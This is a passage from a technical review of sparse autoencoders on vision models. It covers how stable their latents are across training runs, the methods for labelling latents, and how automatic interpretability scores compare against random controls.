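| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 64.6% |
| DINOv3 | 50.7% |
| CLIP | 50.1% |

Training on captions doesn't seem to determine the result. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions but differ by 26 points, and DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without them, differ by 33. It's also unclear how much these shares would vary, since each model had only two runs.

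Chance alone doesn't explain the matches. Among 7,680 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest one to any given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.15. Still, the table's cutoff of 0.5 is lenient. Fel and colleagues describe a direction that was the second most important for "rabbit" in one run and had no counterpart in another. The best similarity in the other run was 0.58, so this table would count the direction as having returned.

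Common directions may return more reliably than rare ones. Li (2026) reports in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) compared five SAEs on SigLIP embeddings and found the most active latents stable. This is weak evidence about rarely active latents, which in Pythia were the most likely to be missing from other runs.

### Whether removing a match has the same effect

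Two latents can have the same direction but be active on different patches. Li therefore compared what happens when a researcher removes each of them. The test subtracts a latent's contribution from every token at one layer, runs the rest of the vision model and records the change in its output, δ. It then does the same with the latent's match from another run, which gives δ′. The error, summed over a set of images, is

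$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same way but only half as much barely passes.

Li trained five SAEs with an L1 penalty in each of three settings. Li then sampled 128 latents from each SAE and matched every sampled latent with one from each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

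| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active latents per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs whose directions and encoder rows both have a similarity above 0.7 | 20% | 52% | 79% |
| Pairs that pass | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Sampled latents that pass in all four other runs | 50 of 640 | 211 of 640 | 368 of 640 |

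No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or froze the second SAE's directions at their random initial values. The matches in the table are therefore far better than chance.

Dictionary size also seems to matter. When the dictionary grows from 3,072 to 6,144 latents, the share of passing pairs at DINOv2's layer 11 falls from 70 to 41 percent, even though Li developed the test on the larger dictionary.

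The pairs that fail despite similar directions are easier to understand from the error at the edited layer, before later layers transform it. That error equals 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how well the latents' activity agrees across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.9 and equal strengths, the error is 0.2 if the latents are active in exactly the same way (ρ = 1) and 0.56 if ρ is 0.8. The layer error predicted the output test's result for about 99 percent of pairs, so a researcher can usually skip that slower test.

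Some failures might come from splitting, where a second run uses several latents to represent what the first run represents with one. Li tested this by replacing a latent with up to eight latents from the other run, which raised the number of passing pairs by at most five per setting. Using a weighted sum of all the other run's latents added between 41 and 62 passing pairs. Splitting therefore doesn't explain most of the failures.

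### Directions shared by different models

Cosine similarity doesn't work for comparing directions from two different vision models, because the models' activations belong to different spaces and may have different numbers of dimensions. A researcher can instead show both models the same images and check whether a latent from each is active on the same ones.

According to Li, Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) train one SAE jointly over several vision models with a shared code in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. Each latent then has a counterpart in every model, so researchers don't need to match latents after training.

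A latent that helps to reconstruct activations from several networks is unlikely to be a quirk of one, but joint training also favours such latents. Suppose two models both store "dog" at strength 4 and only the first stores "facing left", at strength 3. A shared latent for "dog" removes a squared error of 16 from each model, 32 in total, while a latent for "facing left" removes 9. If the code has room for only one, it will be "dog". A joint dictionary can therefore miss concepts that only one model has, and the number of shared latents doesn't show how much the models would share if each had a separately trained SAE.

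Finding the same direction separately in two models is stronger evidence. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and the similar latents in DINOv2 may be an example. But the models may share a direction because they learned from similar photos. If yellow things are often striped in both models' training images, an SAE trained on either model could learn a single "yellow and striped" direction, even if the model stores the two properties separately.

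### What a returning direction is evidence for

Stability is weak evidence against an artifact, because the same loss and data can produce the same artifact every time. If a "yellow and striped" direction lowers the L1 penalty, it does so in every run and should return reliably. A gap caused by absorption could return for the same reason.

Researchers can also increase stability by limiting what an SAE can learn. An SAE whose directions are fixed in advance is perfectly stable but reveals nothing about the model. Milder limits can also make reconstruction less accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, on GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents but explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. When they trained TopK SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable directions disappeared. Stability can therefore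 show that a dictionary depends on structure the model has learned, but not that each direction matches a concept.

A direction that is missing from a second run may still represent a real concept. One of the latents that Paulo and Belrose found responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A program could predict the latent's activity well from that description, but its match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. The concept is real but rare, and an SAE with a limited number of latents may or may not learn one for it. Several runs are much more informative than two for rare directions. If such a direction appears in 30 percent of runs, it will probably be absent from a single second run, but there is a 96 percent chance that it will appear in at least one of nine further runs.

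### Whether unnamed directions return less often

In language models, directions that return less often are also harder to describe. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more runs had better explanations on average, meaning that a program could use them to predict the latents' activity more accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have an explanation that predicted their activity perfectly. Many unstable latents still had usable labels, such as "words starting with 'Tor'", so an unstable direction isn't necessarily unnamed.

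None of the vision studies above directly compares how often named and unnamed directions return. Colin and colleagues come closest. They tested whether people could locate a direction in a new image and whether they could describe it in words, but they checked the effect of stability only on the first test. Using only the stable directions raised or lowered each model's median score by at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they compared stable directions with all directions, which makes any gap between stable and unstable ones look smaller.

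Li wanted to know whether latents that pass the removal test also keep the same names in another run. Li named a latent after a COCO object category if that category accounted for at least half of the latent's activity on patches in each of two separate sets of images. Only 3, 11 and 50 of the 640 sampled latents in the three settings met this criterion, too few for the comparison Li had planned.

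The published counts still allow a rough comparison between named latents and all latents. Each named latent has four matches, and at least 12 of 12, 24 of 44 and 165 of 200 of these pairs pass (100, 55 and 83 percent), compared with 12, 41 and 70 percent of all pairs. Latents with an object name therefore seem to return more often. But this result is based on very few latents, and "unnamed" here only means that no COCO object fits, so a latent for motion blur would count as unnamed. Latents for common objects may also be active more often than the rest, which alone could make them more likely to return.

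## How a direction gets a label, and where labelling fails

An SAE learns directions without names, and researchers name them afterwards. They can look for something common to the images that activate a latent, match the latent to words, or change its activation and see what happens. These methods sometimes give the same latent different labels, so whether a direction counts as unnamed depends partly on the method.

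### Labels from the most active images

The usual method starts by running many images through the vision model and the SAE. For each latent, a program averages the activation over all patches of each image and keeps the few images with the highest averages. A person or a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) then describes what these images have in common. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) uses the top five images and marks where the latent is active, either by covering the patches where it is inactive (a mask) or by tinting the patches where it is active (a heatmap).

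The typical mistake is to name something that merely appears in the same photos as what the latent responds to. If a latent responds to branches, and the photos that activate it most strongly all show birds on branches, the label may well be about birds.

Five images are also a small sample. A latent that is active on one in a thousand of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images is active on 1,280 of them, and the top five are the most extreme 0.4 percent of those. Ferrando and colleagues found that labels improved little once the collection exceeded about 15,000 images, perhaps because more images supply stronger examples but not more typical ones. Averaging over patches also biases the selection toward images in which the latent covers a large area. For example, an activation of 40 on a single patch counts for less than an activation of 1 on 50 patches.

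The label also depends on the instructions given to the model that writes it. Ferrando and colleagues ask for a single sentence and tell the model to favour a more general interpretation. A latent for curves at one angle could therefore be labelled "curved lines", which would wrongly imply that it responds to curves at every angle.

### Captions of highlighted regions

Researchers developed some labelling methods for single neurons before they applied SAEs to vision transformers. One of these is MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). It was trained to imitate more than 50,000 human descriptions, according to *DeViL* (2023). The people who wrote them saw a neuron's top 15 images, masked to show only the regions where the neuron was active.

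To label a new neuron, MILAN looks for a description s that fits the neuron's top images E but would not fit just any images. According to *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such descriptions, one network estimates how probable a description is given the images, and another estimates how probable it is in general. MILAN then picks the description with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log p(s \mid E) - \lambda \log p(s)$$

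The second term lowers the score of descriptions that are common anyway, and λ sets how much.

MILAN's labels often name the objects but omit the visual detail. In a random selection of examples, a person described one unit as "curvatures of different objects", and MILAN labelled it "the edges of objects". Another unit, which a person described as "green animals and plants", was labelled "grass", which omits the colour and the animals. MILAN also depends on its collection of human descriptions, and *CoSy* notes that this limits its use on other tasks.

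Newer systems can also lose visual detail when they replace images with captions. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) found in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* that vision-language models often described a latent's masked images poorly when asked to summarise them directly. They therefore have one model caption each image and a second model infer the common concept from the captions. The second model never sees the images, so it can't recover a texture or layout that the captions leave out. Chiaburu and colleagues also use captions for their autointerpretability score, which rates how well a label predicts a latent's activity. They caption each square of a grid separately, so a row of three windows may become three captions that each mention one window.

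### Choosing from a word list

CLIP-Dissect avoids captions by choosing from a fixed list. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, need only a network, a collection of unlabelled images and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. The method has three steps:

1. CLIP compares every image with every word.
2. The network processes the same images, and a program records the neuron's average activation on each.
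3. The program picks the word whose match with the images best fits the neuron's activity.

For the last step, Oikarinen and Weng got the best results with a variant of MILAN's score that takes its probabilities from CLIP. Suppose that a neuron's two top images show birds on branches, and that for each image CLIP gives "bird" a probability of 0.4 and "branch" 0.3. Multiplying over the two images gives 0.16 for "bird" and 0.09 for "branch". Suppose also that the general probability is 0.2 for "bird" and 0.05 for "branch". With λ = 1, the score divides each product by the label's general probability, so "branch" scores higher (0.09/0.05 = 1.8) than "bird" (0.16/0.2 = 0.8). With λ = 0, it leaves out this division, and "bird" scores higher. The variant also lets images count partially, instead of strictly separating top images from the rest.

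The choice of word list has a large effect on how accurate the labels are. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for a class, so the right label is known. They scored how close in meaning the chosen words were to the class names, with 1 being a perfect match. The average score was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.47 with 10,000, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names themselves. The network and images were the same each time, so the low scores came mostly from missing words. For example, a list of single words can't contain the class name "sea lion".

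Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, but the descriptions were a good match for 65.5 percent of 500 chosen at random. This figure doesn't apply directly to SAE latents. The method sometimes chooses a word that is too abstract for the neuron, and it gives every neuron a word from its list, even when none fits well.

### The nearest word to a direction

With CLIP, it is possible to label a direction without looking at any images. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, train an SAE on the output of CLIP's image encoder, which lies in the same space as the output of its text encoder. They encode 20,000 common words and give each latent the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the latent's direction:

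$$\text{label}(k) = \arg\max_{v}\;\cos\big(d_k,\,T(v)\big)$$

Here T(v) is the text vector of word v. The method produced labels such as "turquoise", "fog" and "asleep", and the images that activated the "asleep" latent showed sleeping animals of several species. It needs a shared image-text space, so it can't label DINOv2's directions. CLIP-Dissect can label them because it uses CLIP only to compare images with words.

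Rao and colleagues asked people to judge latents whose directions had high, medium and low similarity to their assigned words. The names were less accurate when the similarity was lower, and Rao and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary would help. But the top images of the low-similarity latents also had less in common, which a missing word wouldn't explain. Some of these latents may therefore lack a visible theme as well as a good label.

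CLIP's image vectors and text vectors also tend to lie in separate regions of their shared space, a pattern known as the modality gap. Training only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to others, so the two regions don't have to overlap. In a small example, let the first of three numbers be 1 for images and −1 for text, and let the other two stand for "dog" and "stripes". A photo of a dog is (1, 1, 0) and the word "dog" is (−1, 1, 0), which gives a cosine similarity of 0. The word "stripes", at (−1, 0, 1), has a similarity of −0.5, so "dog" is the better match of the two. But a vague word that lies closer to the images, at (−0.2, 0.5, 0.5), has a similarity of 0.29, which is higher than either.

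The gap also makes it hard to choose a similarity score below which a label counts as wrong. In a test on 1,000 latents, Ferrando and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between labels and the image regions where the latents were active. It averaged 0.190 for labels from top images and 0.179 for labels generated from random directions.

### Steering an encoder that sees a blank image

All these methods rely on what a latent's direction or activity resembles. Ferrando and colleagues instead change the model's activations and observe the effect. They work with Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two vision-language models in which a vision encoder passes its output to a language model. They give the encoder a plain white image and steer it by adding a multiple of one latent's direction to the activation at every position. Then they ask the language model to describe the highlighted element. They choose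 the multiple beforehand using 500 latents. The method needs no image collection, and the language model processes only one image per latent.

To compare labels, they used an image generator to make pictures from each one. The table shows how often such a picture activated the latent more strongly than a random photo did, where 0.5 is chance. Where there are two numbers, the first is for masks and the second is for heatmaps.

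| | Steering alone | Top images | Top images with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | 0.675 | 0.723 / 0.791 | 0.788 / 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | 0.773 | 0.782 / 0.857 | 0.810 / 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | 0.655 | 0.768 / 0.775 | 0.823 / 0.833 |

Labels from steering alone scored lower than labels from top images in every comparison. When the researchers added the direction while the language model saw the top images, labels scored 0.03 to 0.07 higher than with top images alone. Steering does pick up something specific to each latent, since real directions scored 0.69 on a sample of latents where random vectors of the same length scored 0.44. Labels from steering also improved with larger language models.

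Steering is most useful for backgrounds and for low-level properties such as textures and repeating patterns. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 latents on which steering and top images differed most in how well the label matched the active region. Steering often correctly labelled a background where the top images led to a label for an animal. For InternVL3, this happened with 125 latents when the top images had heatmaps, but with only 19 when they had masks, which can cover the animal. Adding steering to the heatmaps only reduced the number from 125 to 117. These counts don't show how common the mistake is, because the researchers picked the 300 latents for their disagreement.

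Steering produced some labels for depth and for converging lines. Earlier work on shared dictionaries had identified such latents as unique to DINOv2, but these were in Gemma 3's encoder, which is a version of SigLIP. Ferrando and colleagues call the finding anecdotal, but it suggests that a concept can seem absent from a model because the labelling method missed it.

The method can also produce labels that don't come from the direction. When the largest Gemma 3 model received the white image without any steering, it described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller models correctly described a blank image. Steering also shows how a direction affects the output, which can differ from when its latent is active. For example, a latent might be active on all birds except chickens because a chicken latent has absorbed that part of the concept. Steering might well yield the label "bird",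 which describes the direction correctly but wrongly implies that the latent is active on chickens.

### One latent with three labels

One latent in Ferrando and colleagues' study got a different label from each method. Using the top images gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." Steering gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries." Combining the two gave "Flowering tree branch."

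All three labels mention branches, so the bird is probably just part of the scene. It is unclear from the labels whether blossoms or berries matter, or whether bare twigs would be enough to activate the latent. The density in the second label might be a side effect of steering, which adds the direction everywhere in the image, while on a real photo the latent may be active only along a few twigs.

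To decide between the labels, a researcher could collect new photos of bare branches, branches with blossoms, branches with berries, and birds on wires, and record the latent's activation on each set. If the latent is equally active on all three sets of branches and inactive on the birds on wires, then all three labels are wrong, and the best label is the everyday word "branches".

### Redrawing the image

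A change in a latent can also become a picture instead of a sentence. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use a decoder that rebuilds an image from the patch tokens of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. They multiply the latent's activation z_k by a factor γ and change the patch's activation x accordingly:

$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,d_k$$

The factor γ multiplies the latent's contribution, so γ = 0 removes it and γ = 4 quadruples it. The method makes this change only in the patches that account for most of the latent's activity, then runs the rest of the encoder and redraws the image. The difference between the images with the latent weakened and strengthened shows what the direction represents.

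One latent's top images showed birds with pale tail feathers, so the latent could have been responding to the tail's colour, its pose or the fact that the bird was flying. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the latent, the tail turned whiter, which suggests that the latent responded to colour.

The test of the method covered 1,000 latents for each combination of encoder and image collection, with five pairs of new photos per latent. The photos in each pair were very similar overall but activated the latent to very different degrees. GPT-5.6-Terra, a vision-language model, had to pick the photo with the higher activation. The table gives its accuracy for DINOv3 in percent; guessing would give 50. NABirds, like CUB, contains photos of birds.

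| Evidence given to the model | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label written from top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and redrawn images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Redrawn images helped most with fine distinctions between birds or cars. Adding them to the top images and images with low activation raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations and lowered it by 0.7 points on ImageNet with DINOv3. With 5,000 pairs per combination, each figure has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, so the smallest gains could be chance. Adding images with low activation to the top images raised accuracy more, by 1.7 to 6.9 points.

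The benchmark leaves out latents with more than 20 percent of their activity on the background, so it probably misses latents for whole-image properties and the "Elsewhere" latents, both of which are among the hardest to name. The redrawn images aren't fully reliable either. When Gu and colleagues ran them through the encoder again, the latent changed in the intended direction in only 64 percent of cases.

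The figure was 87 percent for CLS latents. The decoder can't use the CLS token, so Gu and colleagues find the patch latents that most influence the CLS latent and change them together. In one case, this gradually turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

### Where a latent is active and what activates it

Masks and heatmaps show where a latent is active, but in a vision transformer the cause can be elsewhere. Attention passes information between patches, so a patch of floor can carry information about an object on the other side of the image.

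Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP latent they call "Despair". In one image, its most active patch is on the floor in the background, but the latent is active only when the picture contains both spilled pills and a frowning face. A heatmap would point to the floor. Masks help when a labeller would otherwise name the bird in the top images instead of the branch the latent responds to, but here a mask could hide the pills and the face, which the labeller needs to see.

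To find what caused a latent to activate at one patch, Han and colleagues trace the activation back through the SAE's encoder and the layers of the vision model. At each step, they divide it among the inputs that contributed to it. This gives a score for every patch of the original image. The scores showed that a latent that seemed to represent an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose, so the researchers describe it as a "roaring face" latent.

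They checked the scores by starting with a blank image and adding patches of the original, highest-scoring first. The latent's activation recovered much better with this order than when they ordered the patches by where the latent was active. The advantage was modest for latents that are active in the same place as their cause.

Han and colleagues also reviewed the first 100 latents at each layer by hand and flagged those that were active away from their cause. They found few before layer 9, and all of those were active only on the CLS token. The share of flagged latents peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22. The flagged latents included "knight in armour" and "three". These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. The study used Matryoshka SAEs, some of which put the most widely useful directions first, so the first 100 latents may not be typical.

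DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latents, which are active around a rabbit but not on it, are an extreme case of the same separation. Gu and colleagues found a similar latent in DINOv3, but it was still active on the object, though more weakly than around it. Their SAE allows an average of 32 active latents per patch, compared with eight in the DINOv2 dictionary. This fits the suspicion that a tight limit on active latents causes the inactivity on the object in DINOv2, although the two studies also used different models and types of SAE.

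### What "no label found" means

Most of these methods always return a label. CLIP-Dissect and Discover-then-Name pick the best match from a list of words, even if that match is poor, and a vision-language model will usually write a sentence when prompted. A latent ends up without a label only when a researcher scores the labels and rejects those below a cutoff.

Ferrando and colleagues labelled latents from the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder. They chose the best of three labels for each latent and rejected it if it matched the active region too poorly or if pictures generated from the label activated the latent too weakly. About 5,000 of 7,690 latents passed, leaving roughly 35 percent without an acceptable label.

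That share depends heavily on the cutoffs. The first test uses a segmentation model to outline whatever the label describes, then divides the overlap between the outline and the active region by the total area the two cover. The cutoff was 0.2, and the average for each method was about 0.2, so a slightly different cutoff could change the count considerably. The test also suits objects better than other concepts. A correct label such as "motion blur" could fail because a segmentation model can't easily outline it. "There is a rabbit elsewhere in the image" could also fail when correct, because the segmentation model would probably outline the rabbit, where the latent is least active.

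A failed search therefore shows only that one procedure, with its particular images, vocabulary and cutoff, found no adequate description. The direction can be called unnamed under that procedure, but people may still have a word for it, and the latent may still be meaningful. It is more likely that people lack a word if the search also fails with a larger vocabulary, images from across the latent's activation range, a map of what causes the activation, and related latents shown for comparison.

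Comparing pictures with words can help tell the remaining possibilities apart. In a smaller test on 200 latents, Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Terra write one-sentence labels from all three kinds of image. The model picked the right photo 67.1 percent of the time when given the label and 72.9 percent when given the images themselves. Adding redrawn images improved accuracy with the images but not with the label, so the redrawn images seem to contain information that the sentence left out. Gu and colleagues attribute this to how little a single sentence can hold.

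These are averages, but a researcher could make the same comparison for each latent. If the images lead to correct predictions on new photos and no written label does, the latent may represent a category that people can recognise but don't yet have words for. If neither leads to correct predictions, the latent is more likely to be a mixture or an artifact, unless the model making the predictions can't detect the property it represents.

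## Automatic interpretability scores and random controls

A good label predicts when a latent is active on new images, but testing this with people is slow. In a survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, participants needed 25 minutes on average for two latents. At that pace, one person would need about 2,560 hours for a dictionary of 12,288 latents. Researchers therefore use programs to score labels, or to score latents without any label. These scores need checking, because an SAE with random parts can also score well.

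### Predicting activations from a label

The autointerpretability score (AIS) comes from research on language models. It measures how well someone who knows only the label can predict the latent's activations, with a language model in the role of that person. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images:

1. Train an SAE on patch tokens and choose the latents to score. They discarded latents that were active on too few patches and kept the 200 with the highest average activation.
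2. Divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 squares. A vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square. Average the latent's activation over each square and round it to a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the latent's maximum.
3. Find the ten images with the highest average activation. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, 80 pairs in all, and ask it for the common concept in one sentence.
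4. Give the language model this label and the captions of ten other images, namely the remaining five top images and five random ones. It predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares.
5. Compute the correlation between the predictions p and the true values t:

$$\text{AIS} = \frac{\sum_j (p_j - \bar p)(t_j - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (p_j - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)^2}}$$

The AIS is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true values, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the latent tends to be active where its label implies it won't be. An SAE's score is the average AIS of its latents. Here the average covers only the 200 most active of 12,288 latents (1.6 percent), so it can't show how many latents in the dictionary lack a good label.

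One latent, from an SAE trained on bird photos, received a label about green vegetation and an AIS of 0.76. But in the examples behind that label, its activation was 6 on a square of cloudy sky and only 5 on a square of grass. A label can score well despite such a mismatch because half of the test images are random. Suppose a latent has an activation of 6 on every square of its top images and 1 on every square of the random ones. Plants fill half of the squares in the top images and none in the random ones, and the language model predicts 9 for plants and 0 for everything else. The AIS is then 0.58, although the latent doesn't distinguish plants from anything else within an image.

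### Scores for three types of SAE

Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, using images from CUB (birds), 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech 101 (everyday objects). For each SAE type, the table gives the range over the nine combinations of model and image collection. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach and colleagues, 2025) introduced the score in the last row, which needs no label.

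| | L1 penalty | TopK | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents per patch, out of 12,288 | about 6,150 | about 2,400 | about 100 |
| Share of variance explained | 93–99% | 90–99% | 89–99% |
| Mean AIS | 0.15–0.35 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.28–0.43 |
| Mean Monosemanticity Score | 0.003–0.106 | 0.002–0.058 | 0.0004–0.015 |

All 27 SAEs reconstruct the activations well, but their AIS ranges from almost nothing to 0.43, so good reconstruction doesn't imply good labels.

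The table doesn't show which sparsity rule gives the most nameable latents, because the three types of SAE also differ greatly in how many latents are active per patch. About half of the latents in the L1 SAEs are active on a typical patch. Both the L1 and the TopK SAEs use more latents per patch than the activation has dimensions (384 for this DINOv2 model and 768 for the other two), so their codes are hardly sparse. The DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues has eight active latents per patch, and a TopK SAE with a limit that low might score very differently. Matching pursuit has by far the sparsest codes and the highest scores, but the L1 SAEs, which have the densest codes, score higher than the TopK ones.

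Some of the labels behind the lowest average may also be wrong in an informative way. For the TopK SAE trained on the standard transformer and bird photos, the mean AIS is 0.02, yet 43 percent of the latents have a correlation that differs significantly from zero. Positive and negative correlations must therefore nearly cancel out. A negative correlation could arise if a label names the bird but the latent is active mainly in the area around it, as with DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latents. The 43 percent is probably too high, though, because the significance test treats squares from the same image as independent, and they aren't.

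### The Monosemanticity Score

The Monosemanticity Score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. In the version that Chiaburu and colleagues use, aᵢ is the latent's strongest activation on any patch of image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A second vision encoder supplies sᵢₗ, the cosine similarity between images i and l. For n images, the score of latent k is

$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{l \neq i} a_i\,a_l\,s_{il}$$

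A pair of images counts most when the latent is strongly active on both. But the formula divides by the number of all pairs, not by the total weight a_i a_l, which greatly lowers the scores of rare latents. In a set of 1,000 images, a latent active at full strength on ten very similar ones (s = 0.9) and inactive on the rest scores 0.00008. A latent active at nearly full strength on all 1,000, with an average similarity of 0.1, scores about 0.1. Dividing by the total weight would reverse the order, giving 0.9 and 0.1. This may explain why matching pursuit, with the fewest active latents, has the lowest Monosemanticity Scores and the highest AIS.

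The score also depends on the image collection. It is highest on CUB for every type of SAE and every vision model, and all the images in CUB show birds, so any two are fairly similar. The second encoder, which measures the similarity, affects the score too. Chiaburu and colleagues used a different one for each vision model, so differences between vision models may come partly from this encoder.

AIS did not correlate with the Monosemanticity Score across the 27 SAEs. Among the L1 SAEs, for instance, those for SigLIP have the lowest Monosemanticity Scores on each image collection and the highest AIS. Whether an SAE's latents rate as easier to interpret than the model's own neurons can also depend on which score is used. In the final layer of DINOv2, with bird photos, the neurons have a lower AIS than the latents of an L1 SAE (0.28 against 0.35) but a higher Monosemanticity Score (0.060 against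 0.050).

Neither score correlates strongly with properties of the dictionary, such as its sparsity or the overlap between its directions. The strong correlations are all among these properties. In one, sparser SAEs have more overlap, which conflicts with the linear representation hypothesis. But the measure of overlap is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, so one near-duplicate among 75 million pairs is enough to bring it close to 1. The 27 SAEs also fall into three types, so a correlation across all of them may mainly reflect differences between the types.

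### How well AIS agrees with people

Chiaburu and colleagues compared AIS with human judgement on two latents from a matching-pursuit SAE, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five images per latent, with each square's activation marked low, medium or high, and described what the latent responded to. They then marked the squares of ten new images per latent.

For each of the new images, the researchers correlated the markings with the true values. They left out six images on which the latent was inactive everywhere, because the correlation is undefined for those. On the remaining 14, the people's scores correlated with the language model's at r = 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost absent to close.

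The language model predicted the activations better than the average participant (0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water), although it saw only captions. So AIS isn't obviously too low for latents like these. But both latents have everyday names, so the study can't show whether AIS agrees with people on latents that are hard to name. The researchers also excluded 5 of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both latents were missing or very vague, though such descriptions would be part of the result for a latent that is hard to name.

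A low AIS can also come from the scoring procedure. Captions lose visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues note that most common words in the labels are generic. The grid loses detail too. DINOv2 divides an image into 16 by 16 patches, and each grid square averages 16 patches, so a latent active only along a thin outline contributes little to any square. The language model also affects the score. For one fixed SAE, the mean AIS was 0.20 with a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters and 0.35 with one of 12 billion.

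To check that the captions carry information, the researchers shuffled them among the squares. The mean AIS fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the original score didn't come from the procedure alone. Testing whether the SAE has learned anything requires a second SAE with random parts, because shuffling the captions left the latents unchanged.

### Untrained SAEs and random activations

Klotz and colleagues made this comparison for CLIP. They computed several scores for trained SAEs, for a TopK SAE with random, untrained weights, and for random numbers in place of latent activations. A useful score should fall sharply in the second and third cases. Their own scores, which match latents to human annotations and test the response to edited images, did so on both birds and everyday scenes. Three existing scores did not do so reliably:

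- The Monosemanticity Score changed little across the three conditions on either image collection.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which uses a trained predictor to relate latents to annotated attributes, was similarly insensitive on the birds but not on the everyday scenes.
- CKNNA, which measures whether images that are close together in CLIP's space stay close together in the SAE's code, fell for random numbers but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

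The CKNNA result is less surprising given that multiplying activations by a large random matrix roughly preserves the distances between them. An untrained encoder can therefore keep neighbours together without separating any concepts.

The Monosemanticity Score has a similar weakness. If a latent's activity is unrelated to image content, the activation-weighted similarity of its images is close to the average similarity of the whole collection, which is already high for bird photos. A trained latent stands out only if its images resemble one another more than random bird photos do, and averaging over all latents can hide the ones that stand out.

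The main objection to the test is that it averages the Monosemanticity Score over a whole SAE, which Klotz and colleagues acknowledge the score wasn't designed to rate. The score might still rank the latents within one dictionary usefully, even though its average doesn't distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one. Klotz and colleagues didn't include AIS, so their controls don't show how an untrained vision SAE would score on it.

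### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

With artificial data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of these directions. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with some direction in the SAE's dictionary.

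When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, which shows that the task was solvable. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (three out of 3,200 for BatchTopK).

In a second test, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other types only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. Most latents in such a dictionary match no feature in the data, which would presumably make some of them hard to name.

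The features in this test occur independently, unlike those in real images. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. They also ran the four autoencoder types on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated, and TopK again recovered the features best. It's still unclear how much of this applies to vision models, since nobody knows how many features these models have or how common each one is.

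### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues designed a stricter control than an untrained SAE. They fix part of the SAE at random values and train the rest. All of these tests use language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. The control has three versions:

- **Fixed directions.** The decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder and the biases learn.
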